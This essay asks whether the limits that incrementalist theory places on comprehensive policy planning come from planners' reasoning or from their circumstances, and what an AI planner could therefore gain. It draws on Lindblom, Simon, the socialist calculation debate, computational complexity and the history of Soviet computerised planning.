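# Whether the limits behind policy incrementalism are cognitive or environmental

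## What did incrementalists say planners cannot do, and why?

Incrementalism is the theory that governments facing complex questions change existing policy in small steps, correct themselves by trial and error, and are mostly right to do so. The American economist and political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the theory its classic statement in 1959. He was arguing against an ideal then familiar from administration textbooks, in which planners rank all the goals, list all the options, trace all the consequences of each, and pick the best. Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke called this ideal "synoptic" planning, as Atkinson (2011) notes in *Lindblom's lament*. It is also called comprehensive planning.

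Incrementalists deny that anyone can plan complex policy synoptically. Their reasons matter more than they used to, because a planner might now be a machine. If people fail because they cannot calculate fast enough or keep enough in mind, a machine that reasons much better might succeed. But a better reasoner could fail for much the same reasons as people if the trouble is that nobody has the facts, citizens want incompatible things, or societies are hard to predict however hard one thinks. Lindblom gave reasons of both sorts, often together, and had little cause to separate them when every planner he might have had in mind was human.

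Lindblom's readers have not settled whether the limits on planners are cognitive or environmental. Pal, in *Assessing incrementalism*, traces the doctrine largely to limits in human reasoning, but warns that Lindblom stressed different limits in different versions of it. *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making* gives the reasons as disagreement over objectives and an inadequate knowledge base, neither of which is obviously cognitive.

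### The administrator and the price level

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, began with an administrator who has to make policy on inflation and tries to do it comprehensively. The administrator would first list every value that inflation affects, such as full employment, reasonable business profits, the safety of small savings, and avoiding a stock market crash, then rank these values and work out how much of each is worth how much of every other. Lindblom thought this alone would take a "prodigious inquiry" into what the members of the society value, and an equally prodigious set of calculations. The administrator would then list every possible policy, from strict central control without prices or markets to a free market without public controls. Finally, the administrator would compare them all, with whatever help price theory could give, and choose the policy that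 achieves the most.

In *Ends and Means in Planning*, Edward Banfield, a political scientist who studied city planning, described rational planning in nearly the same terms as Lindblom, so Lindblom's description was not a straw man. Banfield's planner lists every possible course of action, identifies every consequence of each, and selects the course with the preferred consequences. But Banfield also said that the planner works within conditions set by the situation, including the available information and time.

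Given the same job, an administrator who muddles through sets out to keep prices level. Full employment and perhaps one or two other concerns may complicate the goal, but the administrator leaves most of society's values aside for the present and does not try to rank the few that remain. *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (Lindblom, 1961) gives a fuller account, in which such a decision-maker considers only policies slightly different from the existing one, studies only the respects in which they differ, and treats the choice as one in a succession. If the options are a somewhat tighter limit on consumer credit and a somewhat smaller budget for public works, the administrator does not need to know how an economy without prices would behave. A rough idea of how next year would differ under the two changes is enough, and if it proves wrong, the next step can repair some of the damage.

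The muddler handles values in the same piecemeal way. Lindblom compared the muddler to a shopper, who does not work out a general rate of exchange between apples and oranges before going to buy fruit. The shopper chooses from what is on sale, and the choice reveals the preference to the shopper as well as to others. Lindblom observed that policy analysts find it very hard to say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they are comparing particular policies that offer slightly different amounts of each.

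Lindblom openly described the method as outright neglect of important consequences, but he argued that what one official neglects, somebody else will look after. He imagined a President who proposes a large highway programme for defence, traffic and economic development. The President's advisers do not consider the owners of toll roads, the states that would lose out, or church attendance. The states and the toll-road authorities speak up when the bill reaches Congress. The churches respond years later, when they find that too many people are out driving on Sunday, and they can do so without connecting the driving to the highway programme. Lindblom called this process partisan mutual adjustment, in which many decision-makers, each with a partial view, adapt to one another until the result reflects more considerations than any one of them took into account.

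The defence works only if the neglected parties have a voice and the damage is slow enough for them to use it in time. Atkinson reports the best-known criticism on this point, made by the political scientist Ian Lustick in 1980. Lustick argued that small steps work well where causes and effects vary smoothly, but badly where there are thresholds or where a decision cannot be divided, as with a large weapons purchase. Atkinson adds the example of a collapsing cod fishery, where it is hard to imagine small adjustments being an adequate response. These criticisms do not show that comprehensive planning is feasible, since incrementalism can be unsafe and still be the only method anyone can carry out.

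### Lindblom's reasons

In the 1959 article, Lindblom rejected the comprehensive method, arguing that it assumes intellectual capacities and sources of information that people do not have. He thought it even more absurd because the time and money for any policy problem are limited.

Lindblom argued the point more carefully two years later. Economists who studied the federal budget judged budgeting by standards such as clear objectives, explicit comparison of alternatives and a unified review of the whole. Lindblom suspected that these standards appealed to people because of their experience with small problems. Anyone can see that a hammer drives a spike better than a milk bottle does, but it is not as obvious that a comprehensive overview makes for better budgets, and he could find no demonstration that it did.

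Lindblom argued that limited information and the limited human ability to "grasp, calculate, and remember" are two major obstacles to an ambitious overview. Some problems, he thought, so far exceed both the available information and a person's abilities that flipping a coin would be better than attempting a reasoned solution. The budget document alone ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings, and he doubted that any person or committee could know it well enough to make the thousands of comparisons that a real overview requires. Even mastering the printed material would not be enough, since the official would also need vast knowledge of government, the economy and the wishes of the citizens. He thought it quite possible that trying harder would make decisions worse by overtaxing minds already at their limit.

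Lindblom granted that governments can push back the limits of a single mind by dividing the work among many people, but he denied that this removes them. Officials at the top still have to coordinate the parts, which is a continuing job. Some elements depend on each other too closely to be divided, so they come back to the top. A sensible division of the work stops being sensible when conditions change and new connections appear. Subordinates misrepresent the facts to their superiors, often on purpose. Every subdivision also develops its own goals. A congressional subcommittee, for example, sees and cares about its own segment of the budget.

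He quoted a practitioner, Charles Hitch, who had worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military. Hitch was an expert in operations research, the mathematical analysis of practical decisions, and in his experience its competence fell by an order of magnitude with each higher level of decision. A simple model could capture most of what matters for traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but he thought the share of the relevant reality that a model could capture in a major foreign-policy decision was almost trivial. This is one expert's impression, not a measurement. It also leaves open whether the limit is cognitive or environmental, because a model of foreign policy might fail by having more variables than anyone could compute with, or by lacking variables that no one knows how to observe.

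In a 1974 book on US defence policy, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Incrementalism vs. comprehensive rationality* (2018), the political scientist Clark Murdock stressed that searching for alternatives and calculating their consequences takes so much time and money that nobody comes near complete knowledge. Lindblom also consistently held that officials and citizens disagree about what policy is for, so a planner has no agreed goal to maximise.

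White (1971), in *The Impact of Management Science on Political Decision Making*, called Lindblom's version of comprehensive planning a caricature. He allowed that the model may be impossible to carry out, either for a society solving its problems or for a single analyst conducting an inquiry, but he recommended it as a checklist. After finishing a piece of work, the analyst tries to reconstruct it as though it had followed the model, and so discovers what is missing. White also thought that incrementalists were too uncritical of their own method, since farm subsidies, urban renewal and the Vietnam War had all come about by increments. These are good points about how to use the ideal, but White and Lindblom mostly agreed about whether anyone can attain it.

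By the late 1970s computers were ordinary equipment in government, but Lindblom held to his position in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979). He wrote that no person, committee or research team could complete the analysis of a complex problem, even with all the resources of "modern electronic computation", because there are too many interacting values, too many possible alternatives, and too many consequences to trace through an uncertain future. He argued that analysts should therefore stop treating completeness as the standard and choose their simplifications deliberately. One such simplification is to compare only small departures from the present. He called any well-considered set of these simplifications "strategic analysis". He added that a fast sequence of small steps can change more than a rare large one.

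Lindblom's 1979 remark about computers combines two limits in one sentence, and they lead to different predictions about a planner with far more computing power. The first limit is quantity. What was "too many" for the machines of 1979 may not be too many for every later machine, so the remark does not imply that more computing could never help. The second limit is the uncertain future. If what happens next depends on facts that nobody has, a faster machine will trace more consequences without showing which of them will occur.

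Looking at how governments behave cannot settle the question either. Atkinson compares Lindblom's theory with that of George Tsebelis, a political scientist who studies veto players, the people or bodies whose consent a change in policy requires. On Tsebelis's account, a country with many veto players whose positions are far apart will pass only incremental laws. The politicians he describes reason well enough and respond fully to their situation, but they lack the consent they need for larger changes. It is well established that governments make policy in small steps, but they may do so because officials cannot work out a grand design or because officials could work one out but never get it passed.

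By *Inquiry and Change* (1990), according to Atkinson, Lindblom had shifted his concern from the biological causes of poor thinking, people's limited capacity to calculate and recall, to the social ones: conformity, inequality, and political docility. He had come to think that the range of options under discussion was even narrower than incrementalism would predict, which is a different problem from being unable to calculate the consequences of those options.

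In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) judges that disjointed incrementalism, Lindblom's name for his full set of simplifications, no longer exists as a clearly identified approach to policy-making. Its components are still used separately, especially searching near the present position, adapting step by step, and drawing on many minds. Anyone who uses them still assumes that complete analysis is out of reach, so the incrementalists' reasons for that assumption remain relevant.

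### Bounded rationality

Like Lindblom, Herbert Simon held that decision-makers run up against limits of their own, and he had worked out the idea for organisations. *Bounded rationality, enactive problem solving, and the neuroscience of social interaction* recounts that he started from public administration and industrial firms, rather than from the bets and lotteries economists used to test individual choice. His term, bounded rationality, means decision-making within the limits of what people know, can attend to and can compute. Simon's decision-makers satisfice rather than maximise, meaning that they search until they find an option that is good enough. Lindblom counted satisficing among the alternatives to the comprehensive method and thought its implications for government were still unexplored.

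Simon came closer than Lindblom to separating the kinds of limit. In work from the 1970s that *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* discusses, he named three: uncertainty about consequences, incomplete information about the alternatives, and complexity that prevents the necessary computation. He then observed that they tend to merge, using chess as an example. Simon called chess a "perfectly certain environment", since the rules are known, both players see the whole board, and there are no dice. A player is uncertain whether a sacrifice will work only because they cannot calculate far enough ahead.

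Poker is different from chess. A player who could calculate without limit would still not see the opponent's cards. This player would know the exact odds and draw every possible inference from the opponent's betting, but would sometimes lose the hand anyway. Both games are uncertain for an ordinary player, but unlimited calculation would remove the uncertainty only in chess. The next question is whether it would also remove the administrator's uncertainty about inflation.

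### The unlimited-reasoning test

Here, a cognitive limit is an obstacle that would disappear if the planner had unlimited computation but its data, its time and everyone else stayed the same. An environmental limit is one that would remain.

In this definition, a planner who reasons without limit makes no mistakes, forgets nothing, thinks of every option anybody could think of, and draws every conclusion the evidence supports, all in an instant. Its data are the records it already holds. Its time is calendar time, so a trial programme that needs two years to produce results still needs two years. "Everyone else" covers voters, subordinates, rivals and foreign governments, who become neither cleverer nor more cooperative.

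"Environmental" here covers whatever lies outside the planner's reasoning, including gaps in the planner's own files. An environmental limit need not be permanent. A government can often close a gap in its data by paying for a survey, but the gap is still environmental because reasoning alone could not close it.

The table applies the test to the obstacles Lindblom named in 1961 and, in the last row, to Murdock's point about cost. The verdicts are judgements, and some readers will classify a row or two differently.

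| Obstacle | With unlimited reasoning | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limited ability to grasp, calculate and remember | Vanishes by definition | Cognitive |
| Limited information | The planner infers all it can from its records, but facts that nobody recorded stay missing | Mixed, mainly environmental |
| Officials at the top must coordinate the subdivisions | One planner can do the whole analysis, so there are no parts of it to coordinate | Cognitive |
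| Some parts of the problem are too interdependent to split off | The planner treats them together | Cognitive |
| A sensible division of the work goes out of date | Analysis needs no division, though departments must still carry out the policy | Mixed, mainly cognitive |
| Subordinates misrepresent the facts | The planner catches contradictions, but not every consistent falsehood | Mixed |
| Subdivisions pursue their own goals | They no longer distort the analysis, and can still distort what happens afterwards | Mixed |
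| Citizens and officials disagree about objectives | The disagreement remains | Environmental |
| Search and calculation cost time and money | Calculation becomes free, while surveys and trials do not | Mixed |

The problems of divided work are more cognitive than they look. Officials divide the analysis only because no single mind can do all of it. Lindblom presented coordination, interdependence and unstable boundaries as problems that observers report in large organisations, but several of these would disappear if one mind could do the whole analysis. The problems that would remain involve other people's conduct, such as a clerk who hides a bad figure or a department that carries out its instructions half-heartedly.

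Better reasoning would also partly ease the limits on information. An unlimited reasoner would learn more from the 2,000-page budget and its hearings than any committee ever has, by noticing which figures cannot all be true and what one agency's spending implies about another's. Some of the information officials call missing is in their files in a form they cannot use, and to that extent their position resembles the chess player's. But even an unlimited reasoner could not work out what a shopkeeper in Ohio would do about a new credit rule if neither the shopkeeper nor anyone else had left any trace of it. Simon compared the mind and its surroundings to the two blades of a pair of scissors, and in the mixed rows both contribute to the limit.

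Lindblom's later worry about conformity is also partly cognitive and partly environmental. A planner with unlimited reasoning would think of the options that convention keeps out of discussion, but the public, which the test leaves unchanged, would still refuse to discuss them.

The table shows what kind of obstacle each one is, but not how much harm it does, so counting the rows can't establish whether cognitive or environmental obstacles matter more. A single environmental obstacle could harm a plan more than all the cognitive ones together.

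### An example with numbers

Invented figures can illustrate the size of these limits. On a scale where doing nothing is worth 0 and an all-knowing planner's plan for the price level is worth 100, real analysts, with the minds and data they have, produce a plan worth 40. Unlimited reasoning applied to the same data would produce one worth 55. If the planner also had all the data that anyone could obtain by the deadline, the plan would be worth 70. No one can do better than that, because the remaining 30 points depend on things that nobody can find out in time or that no plan can change.

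The real plan falls short of the perfect one by 60, and the shortfall divides as follows:

- reasoning: 55 − 40 = 15
- uncollected data: 70 − 55 = 15
- what nobody could remove: 100 − 70 = 30

By the definitions above, the cognitive share is 15 and the environmental share is 45. Better data collection would eliminate a third of the environmental share.

These shares depend on which limit is lifted first. The earlier calculation started with reasoning. If the real analysts were instead first given all the data that anyone could obtain, they would probably gain little, since they were already struggling with what they had. If their plan's score rose from 40 to 45, unlimited reasoning would then raise it to 70, as before. In this order, missing data account for only 5 points of the shortfall and weak reasoning for 25. Together they account for 30 points in either order, and the 30 points that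 nobody could remove stay the same.

The discrepancy of 10 is the value added only when good data and good reasoning are combined. In general, let *x* be the value of the plan that real analysts would make with all obtainable data. Lifting the reasoning limit first adds 15, and lifting it last adds 70 − *x*. These amounts are equal only if *x* is 55. When *x* is lower, as in the example, data and reasoning help each other, as they do when a large set of tax records is useless to people who cannot analyse it. When *x* is higher, each can substitute for the other. Analysts can avoid a long and doubtful inference if the quantity has been measured directly, and the government may not need a survey if analysts can infer the answer. Averaging the two orders would give reasoning 20 and data 10, but the average is a convention and does not describe any real planner.

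For the test as defined, reasoning comes first because the data stay as they are. That order also suits the question of what a planner would gain from better reasoning alone, but it is wrong for a planner who arrives after someone has gathered the data. In the example, such a planner gains 25 instead of 15 from the same reasoning.

These distinctions bear on AI because better AI mainly means better reasoning. An AI with the same records, deadline and public as the administrator should reduce the 15-point gap between real analysts and unlimited reasoning. The 15 points lost to uncollected data will shrink only if someone lets the AI gather more data or gathers it for the AI, which depends on access, money and time as well as intelligence. The last 30 points are, by construction, beyond any planner. So the cognitive part is the only one sure to shrink as AI improves. An AI that planned perfectly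 within the administrator's limits would raise the plan from 40 to 55, a large gain over human analysts that still leaves three quarters of the shortfall. Other numbers could give a very different result. If unlimited reasoning on existing data were worth 90, most of the shortfall that incrementalists attributed to the nature of government would be due to the limits of human analysts.

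## Is comprehensive planning too much computation?

The incrementalists' most clearly cognitive argument is that comprehensive planning requires too much computation. If that were the only obstacle, a large enough computer would remove it. Economists were arguing about this kind of computation long before Lindblom wrote, in the socialist calculation debate. Their specific problem was how to work out how much of each good a country should make, given what people want and what its factories can produce.

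The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate in 1920 by arguing that a country without markets for machines and materials would have no prices for them, and so no rational way to choose between methods of production. Some of his opponents replied that a planning office could write the economy down as a system of equations and solve it. The British economist Lionel Robbins granted in 1934 that this was possible on paper, but he thought it would take millions of equations, and that the data would be out of date before anyone had solved them. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, proposed that a planning board set prices, watch for shortages and surpluses, and revise the prices by trial and error, so that nobody would have to solve the equations (Fernández Salguero, 2026, *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*). By the 1960s Lange thought trial and error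 was unnecessary, because an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

Friedrich Hayek objected that millions of people each hold a piece of the knowledge a planner needs. His objection concerns the data, not the amount of computation. To examine how much computation planning requires, this section assumes for now that the planners have all the data and that it is correct.

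### Adding up a plan

The simplest version of the calculation comes from Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output tables. Suppose a country makes only electricity and coal. Making a unit of electricity takes half a unit of coal, and mining a unit of coal takes a fifth of a unit of electricity. Households want 90 units of electricity and no coal. The power stations need 45 units of coal to make that electricity, the mines need 9 more units of electricity to produce that coal, and the power stations need another 4.5 units of coal to make those 9 units. Each further round is a tenth of the size of the one before, and the totals come to 100 units of electricity and 50 of coal.

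With more products, the planners put the recipes in a table, *A*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the amount of product *i* that goes into one unit of product *j*. If *x* is the list of total outputs and *d* the list of what final users should get, then *Ax* is what production itself uses up, and

x = Ax + d, so x = (I − A)⁻¹d,

where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. The equation has a sensible solution if the rounds keep shrinking, as they do in an economy that makes more than it uses up. Adding the rounds together, d + Ad + A²d and so on, then gives the same answer as inverting the matrix.

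The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, according to a count quoted in the statistician Cosma Shalizi's essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). If we round that to ten million, the table has 10¹⁴ cells. Inverting a table with *n* rows by the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, which is 10²¹ here. A computer that does 10¹⁸ operations a second, as the largest supercomputers do, would finish in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

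In theory the job takes far less work than that. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that two *n* by *n* matrices can be multiplied in about n^(9/4) operations, and in November it released a proof that no method has a smaller exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains both. Inversion has the same exponent as multiplication, so the count for ten million products falls to around 10^15.75, or about six thousandths of a second on the same machine, ignoring the constant that multiplies n^(9/4) in any actual program. Human researchers soon reworked the faster method, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm. Maier nevertheless expects no change in practical computing.

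Planners would have no reason to invert the table anyway, because it is nearly empty. Making a shirt directly uses cloth, thread, buttons, electricity and some dozens of other products, out of millions. If the average product uses 100 others, only 10⁹ of the 10¹⁴ cells contain anything, and one round of adding up takes about 10⁹ multiplications. If each round is half the size of the last, thirty rounds bring the error down to about a billionth. A desktop computer with enough memory can do those 3 × 10¹⁰ multiplications in under a minute, so Robbins's millions of equations are no longer an obstacle. Fernández Salguero's program ran ninety rounds in about eight thousandths of a second on an invented economy of 2,600 sectors, built for a simulated contest between a planner and a market.

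### Choosing a plan

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott argued from calculations like these that central planning had become computationally feasible, and with the economist Allin Cottrell he proposed planning a whole economy in physical units. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), a reply to his critics, Shalizi objected that Cockshott's 1990 method only computes what a given plan requires. It assumes that the planners have already decided how much of everything to make and chosen one way of making each thing, which are decisions that comprehensive planning is supposed to make.

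Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who pioneered linear programming, had put the choice into the problem:

choose y to maximise v·y, subject to Cy ≤ r.

Here *y* lists the outputs, *v* the value of a unit of each, *r* the available resources, and *C* the amount of each resource that a unit of each output uses. Two ways of making the same shoe can appear as two columns of *C*, and the solution shows how many shoes to make each way.

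Shalizi used the best guarantee then available, under which the work grows roughly as n^3.5 for n variables. He generously assumed that a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second. A coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for every product in every place. With only 1,000 places, the number of variables grows a thousandfold and the time grows by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, so one plan would take about a thousand years. Accepting an approximate answer would save very little time under this formula. Computing only the prices and letting firms respond to them would not help either, since as far as anyone knew, that was just as hard as computing the plan.

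The estimate of a thousand years is less reliable than it seems, because the n^3.5 guarantee covers the worst possible problem of each size. With a constant of one, the formula gives about 6 × 10²⁴ steps for 12 million variables, which would take a desktop computer doing 10¹¹ steps a second nearly two million years. Yet Shalizi reported that commercial programs were solving problems of that size in minutes. Real problems are evidently much easier than the worst ones, so the worst-case formula is a poor guide to how much longer a bigger real problem would take. Shalizi did look for helpful structure in the form of an economy that splits into separate parts, and rightly said that no such economy exists, if only because every industry needs labour. But a table can be sparse, or nearly empty, without splitting into separate parts, and programs can exploit that. He argued more convincingly that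 a sparse table without a special structure is hard to share out among many processors for parallel computing.

Algorithms have also improved. Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation, calculated that a benchmark production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster machines and about 43,000 to better algorithms. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song found a method for linear programming whose worst-case running time grows at about n^2.37. This would cut Shalizi's thousand years to about five months, again ignoring constants. Shalizi expected the feasible size of a plan to grow with computing power, and described the difficulties as a matter of "scale, not principle". So linear planning for a whole country, given perfect data and agreed values, is either possible now or close to it.

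### Where the sums explode

Real economies are not linear, however. A regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel, a crew and a runway however few passengers it carries, so the planner has to decide whether to run it at all. Steel mills and software have fixed costs too. Each yes-or-no decision doubles the number of combinations. Sixty give about 10¹⁸, which the supercomputer could check in a second or so, but a hundred give about 10³⁰, which would take it 40,000 years. Shalizi noted that no general-purpose method handles problems like this efficiently. They include the indivisible decisions that Lustick thought small steps handle worst, so they are hard for both incrementalists and comprehensive planners.

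Planning over time multiplies the possibilities in the same way. Suppose a government chooses among 10 options in each period, and each option can have 10 outcomes. Each period multiplies the number of branches by 100, so ten periods give 10²⁰. At one operation per branch, the supercomputer could examine them all in 100 seconds. A computer a million times faster could examine 10²⁶ branches in the same time, which covers only thirteen periods. A four-year term of monthly decisions has 48 periods and 10⁹⁶ branches. In general, a planner that can examine *N* branches can plan log *N* / log *b* periods ahead, where *b* is the number of branches per period, so multiplying the computer's speed by a given factor adds only a fixed number of periods.

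Exhaustive search is the crudest method. If many branches lead to the same situation, the planner can start from the last period and work backwards, solving each situation once. With a million possible situations, ten periods would take 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ steps, which is trivial. But a country can be in far more than a million situations. If 300 yes-or-no facts were enough to describe a situation, there would be 2³⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

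All of this is cognitive under the unlimited-reasoning test, because a planner with unlimited computation would search the whole tree. No machine anyone could build could do that, so a limit can be cognitive and still be permanent. Better AI will let planners search more of the tree, but not all of it.

### Which planning problems are provably hard

A cleverer method might avoid the explosion, and complexity theorists study when one can exist. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it with an amount of work that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is in the class NP if its solutions are easy to check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A proposed group is easy to check, but with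 three billion users there are more than 10^2,200 possible groups of that size, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. A fast method for the general version of this problem would yield fast methods for tens of thousands of others, including finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. Most theorists believe no such method exists, meaning that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open on 3 December 2026, and Fortnow told readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

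When one planner sees the whole situation at every step, the work of planning grows only as a power of the number of possible situations. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning is much harder for a planner who sees only part of the situation, like a government that learns of a recession from late and patchy statistics. The best action then depends on the whole history of reports, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Planning a limited number of steps ahead with partial information is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. That such problems lack fast algorithms is still a conjecture, but it would follow from P ≠ NP.

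When there are several decision-makers, the proof that planning is hard no longer depends on a conjecture. Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved in 2002 that it is NEXP-complete to work out in advance the best instructions for two or more agents who share a goal but see different things, like departments carrying out a common plan. A theorem from the 1960s rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for any problem that hard. Much of the difficulty comes from the agents' inability to pool what they see. If every department could report everything to the centre instantly and at no cost, one planner could decide for all of them, and the problem would be PSPACE-complete again. Opponents also make planning hard. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981, also without relying on a conjecture, that perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size,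 takes exponential time.

Many hardness results had rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproven conjecture that was refuted in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows like 2^(cn), where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is a positive constant. On 26 October OpenAI released an AI's refutation, an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. Anthropic published its own refutation, discovered by an internal Claude model, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

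Some results about planning-like problems lost their support as a consequence. One was that finding the largest group of mutual friends takes exponential time in the number of people. But Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that such conclusions may still be true, and that the new algorithm gives nothing new for the shortest-tour problem. It also doesn't speed up 3-SAT on any real computer. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The results on several decision-makers and on chess never depended on the hypothesis, so they still stand.

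A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day released separate AI proofs of a hardness result, VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and theorists had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for that problem. Superhuman mathematics can thus confirm limits on computation as well as overturn them, and a planner should trust proved limits more than unproved ones.

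### Gwern's reply

The essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that we can learn little from any of this about how capable an AI could be. The essay responds to the writer Ramez Naam, who thought that most interesting problems get harder so steeply that extra intelligence soon helps very little. Gwern says Naam's argument works only if most of the tasks that matter are hard ones, the best agent can solve only slightly larger versions of them than its rivals can, solving a slightly larger version is worth only slightly more, and small advantages stay small over time. Gwern thinks each of these assumptions is doubtful or false.

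There is strong evidence that computationally hard problems can often be solved well enough in practice. Hardness theorems usually concern exact answers to the worst cases. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard, yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest. Planning programs translate their problems into logical form and solve some with millions of variables. Fortnow, who accepts the theory, wrote in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that NP-completeness used to be a reason to give up and is now a reason to try other approaches.

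The branching example supports Gwern too. Suppose good judgement can narrow each period's choices to two options worth considering, with three outcomes each. Every period then multiplies the branches by 6 instead of 100, so 10²⁰ branches reach 25 periods ahead. That is fifteen more periods than before, whereas a million times more hardware added only three. However, the planner no longer knows that its plan is the best, since whatever it ignored may turn out to matter. Lindblom recommended a similar trade-off when he told analysts to choose their simplifications deliberately.

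Gwern's point about rivals is harder to reject, because a rival faces the same explosion of possibilities. Neither people nor machines can play perfect chess, but machines still beat people. Gwern calculated from the ratings of a leading chess program in 2016 and of Magnus Carlsen at his peak that the program would win about 94% of games and about 99.8% of five-game matches. A much smaller edge also adds up over enough contests. Someone with a 55% chance of winning each contest will win most of a series of five 59% of the time, most of 101 about 84% of the time, and most of 1,001 almost always. This arithmetic assumes that the contests are independent, that the rival doesn't learn, and that no single defeat is fatal. Those assumptions fit a trading firm better than a government that decides a few major questions a decade.

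The successes also come from unusual problems, in which the computer already has everything it needs to judge an answer. A route-planning program is given the distances between the cities, and a chess program has the rules and can play millions of games against itself. An economic plan within 0.05% of the best on paper may still be bad if the figures are wrong. Gwern's argument therefore defeats the claim that computational complexity keeps AI close to the human level, but it can't show how far above that level an AI would get at governing, where the planner has to find out how the system works and how well it is doing as it goes.

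How much this matters depends on why plans fail. If a plan has fifty steps that must all succeed, and each step works 95% of the time, the whole plan works about 8% of the time. If better reasoning raises each step to 99%, the plan works about 60% of the time, which is the kind of large return on a small improvement that Gwern has in mind. But if 3% of steps fail for reasons nobody could have predicted from the available data, even the best reasoner can only raise each step to 97% and the plan to about 22%.

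## What happened when planners got computers?

From the 1950s on, computers let governments and companies calculate more each year, while the ministries, suppliers, voters and rivals around them changed much less. Planners still lacked perfect data and agreed goals. Their experience is only a rough version of the unlimited-reasoning test, because nobody came near unlimited reasoning, so a plan that failed with a 1970s mainframe might have worked with a better machine. It therefore helps to find where each plan broke down and ask whether a better calculation would have fixed it.

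### The Soviet network

In 1963 the Soviet leadership approved the first trials of computers in factory management, along with plans for a national network of computer centres. The plans grew into OGAS, a system meant to link all the major units of the economy. Its best-known advocate, the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov, wanted to keep state plans rather than market prices, but use computer models to predict where supply and demand would balance, according to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*. On 1 October 1970 he took the project to the Politburo. Brezhnev and the premier, Kosygin, were absent, and the meeting did not approve the project but did not fully reject it either, according to Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*.

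*Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), written by an outside contractor for the CIA, traces what followed. The design for OGAS, the planned national computer network, came to include 200 regional centres, 2,500 centres for branches of industry and 22,000 smaller ones. The state expected to spend 24.5 billion roubles on computing between 1966 and 1985. By the end of that period, 8.4% of the country's roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises had a computerised management system, which they used mostly for accounting. Among enterprises with more than 500 employees, the share was about a third. Gosplan, the state planning agency, got its own planning system running and tried to make it the core of the national network. Safronov (2019), in *The Gosplan Automated Planning System as a Necessary Step*, therefore rejects the usual view that OGAS was never carried out at all.

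Historians disagree about what stopped the rest. In *The Soviet Internet*, Peters (2016) blames infighting among institutions and rules out technical backwardness, because Soviet military networks worked. In *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, Gerovitch (2015) describes ministries that behaved like separate fiefdoms, each building an incompatible system to protect its power. Safronov (2022) uses archival documents in *Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations of Computerization of Planning in the USSR* and has a different emphasis, concluding that the command economy suffered from a lack of command. Safronov finds that officials did not oppose computerised planning as such, but the hardware and software were weak, planners struggled to turn their work into algorithms, and every agency wanted to lead.

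These accounts are more alike than they seem, since agencies fight over control in all of them. But computing was also a real limit, especially early on. Peters's point about the military shows that Soviet engineers could build networks, but not that industry could have equipped tens of thousands of factories. The necessary machines did not exist in the mid-1960s, and twenty years later the most widely used mainframes still broke down about once a week.

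Computing power was not the only limit, as the contractor's evidence from particular factories shows. The L'vov television plant had one of the best computer systems in the country. Its designers built it to track supplies to the minute, but the planners above the plant scheduled deliveries only to within three or four months. The system was supposed to reduce the working time lost to missing parts, but it barely did. Managers would not have learned any sooner when parts would arrive if they had had a faster computer.

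Factories also had to request metals 125 days before the year began and other materials 45 days before, but most received their orders only about a month before. The computer could calculate the steel needed to the last kilogram, but only by multiplying the amount in each product by a guess at the number of products.

Managers also padded their requests because supplies were unreliable, and ministries, knowing this, cut them. Suppose a ministry always cuts requests by a fifth. A manager who needs 100 tonnes can get them by asking for 125, but would get only 80 after using a computer to report the true need. Something like this happened at the Barnaul Radio Factory, where the ministry kept cutting requests even when accurate computer reports supported them. By the mid-1980s Soviet users had stopped naming equipment as their main problem, and the CIA's contractor judged that the social and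 economic setting had mattered more.

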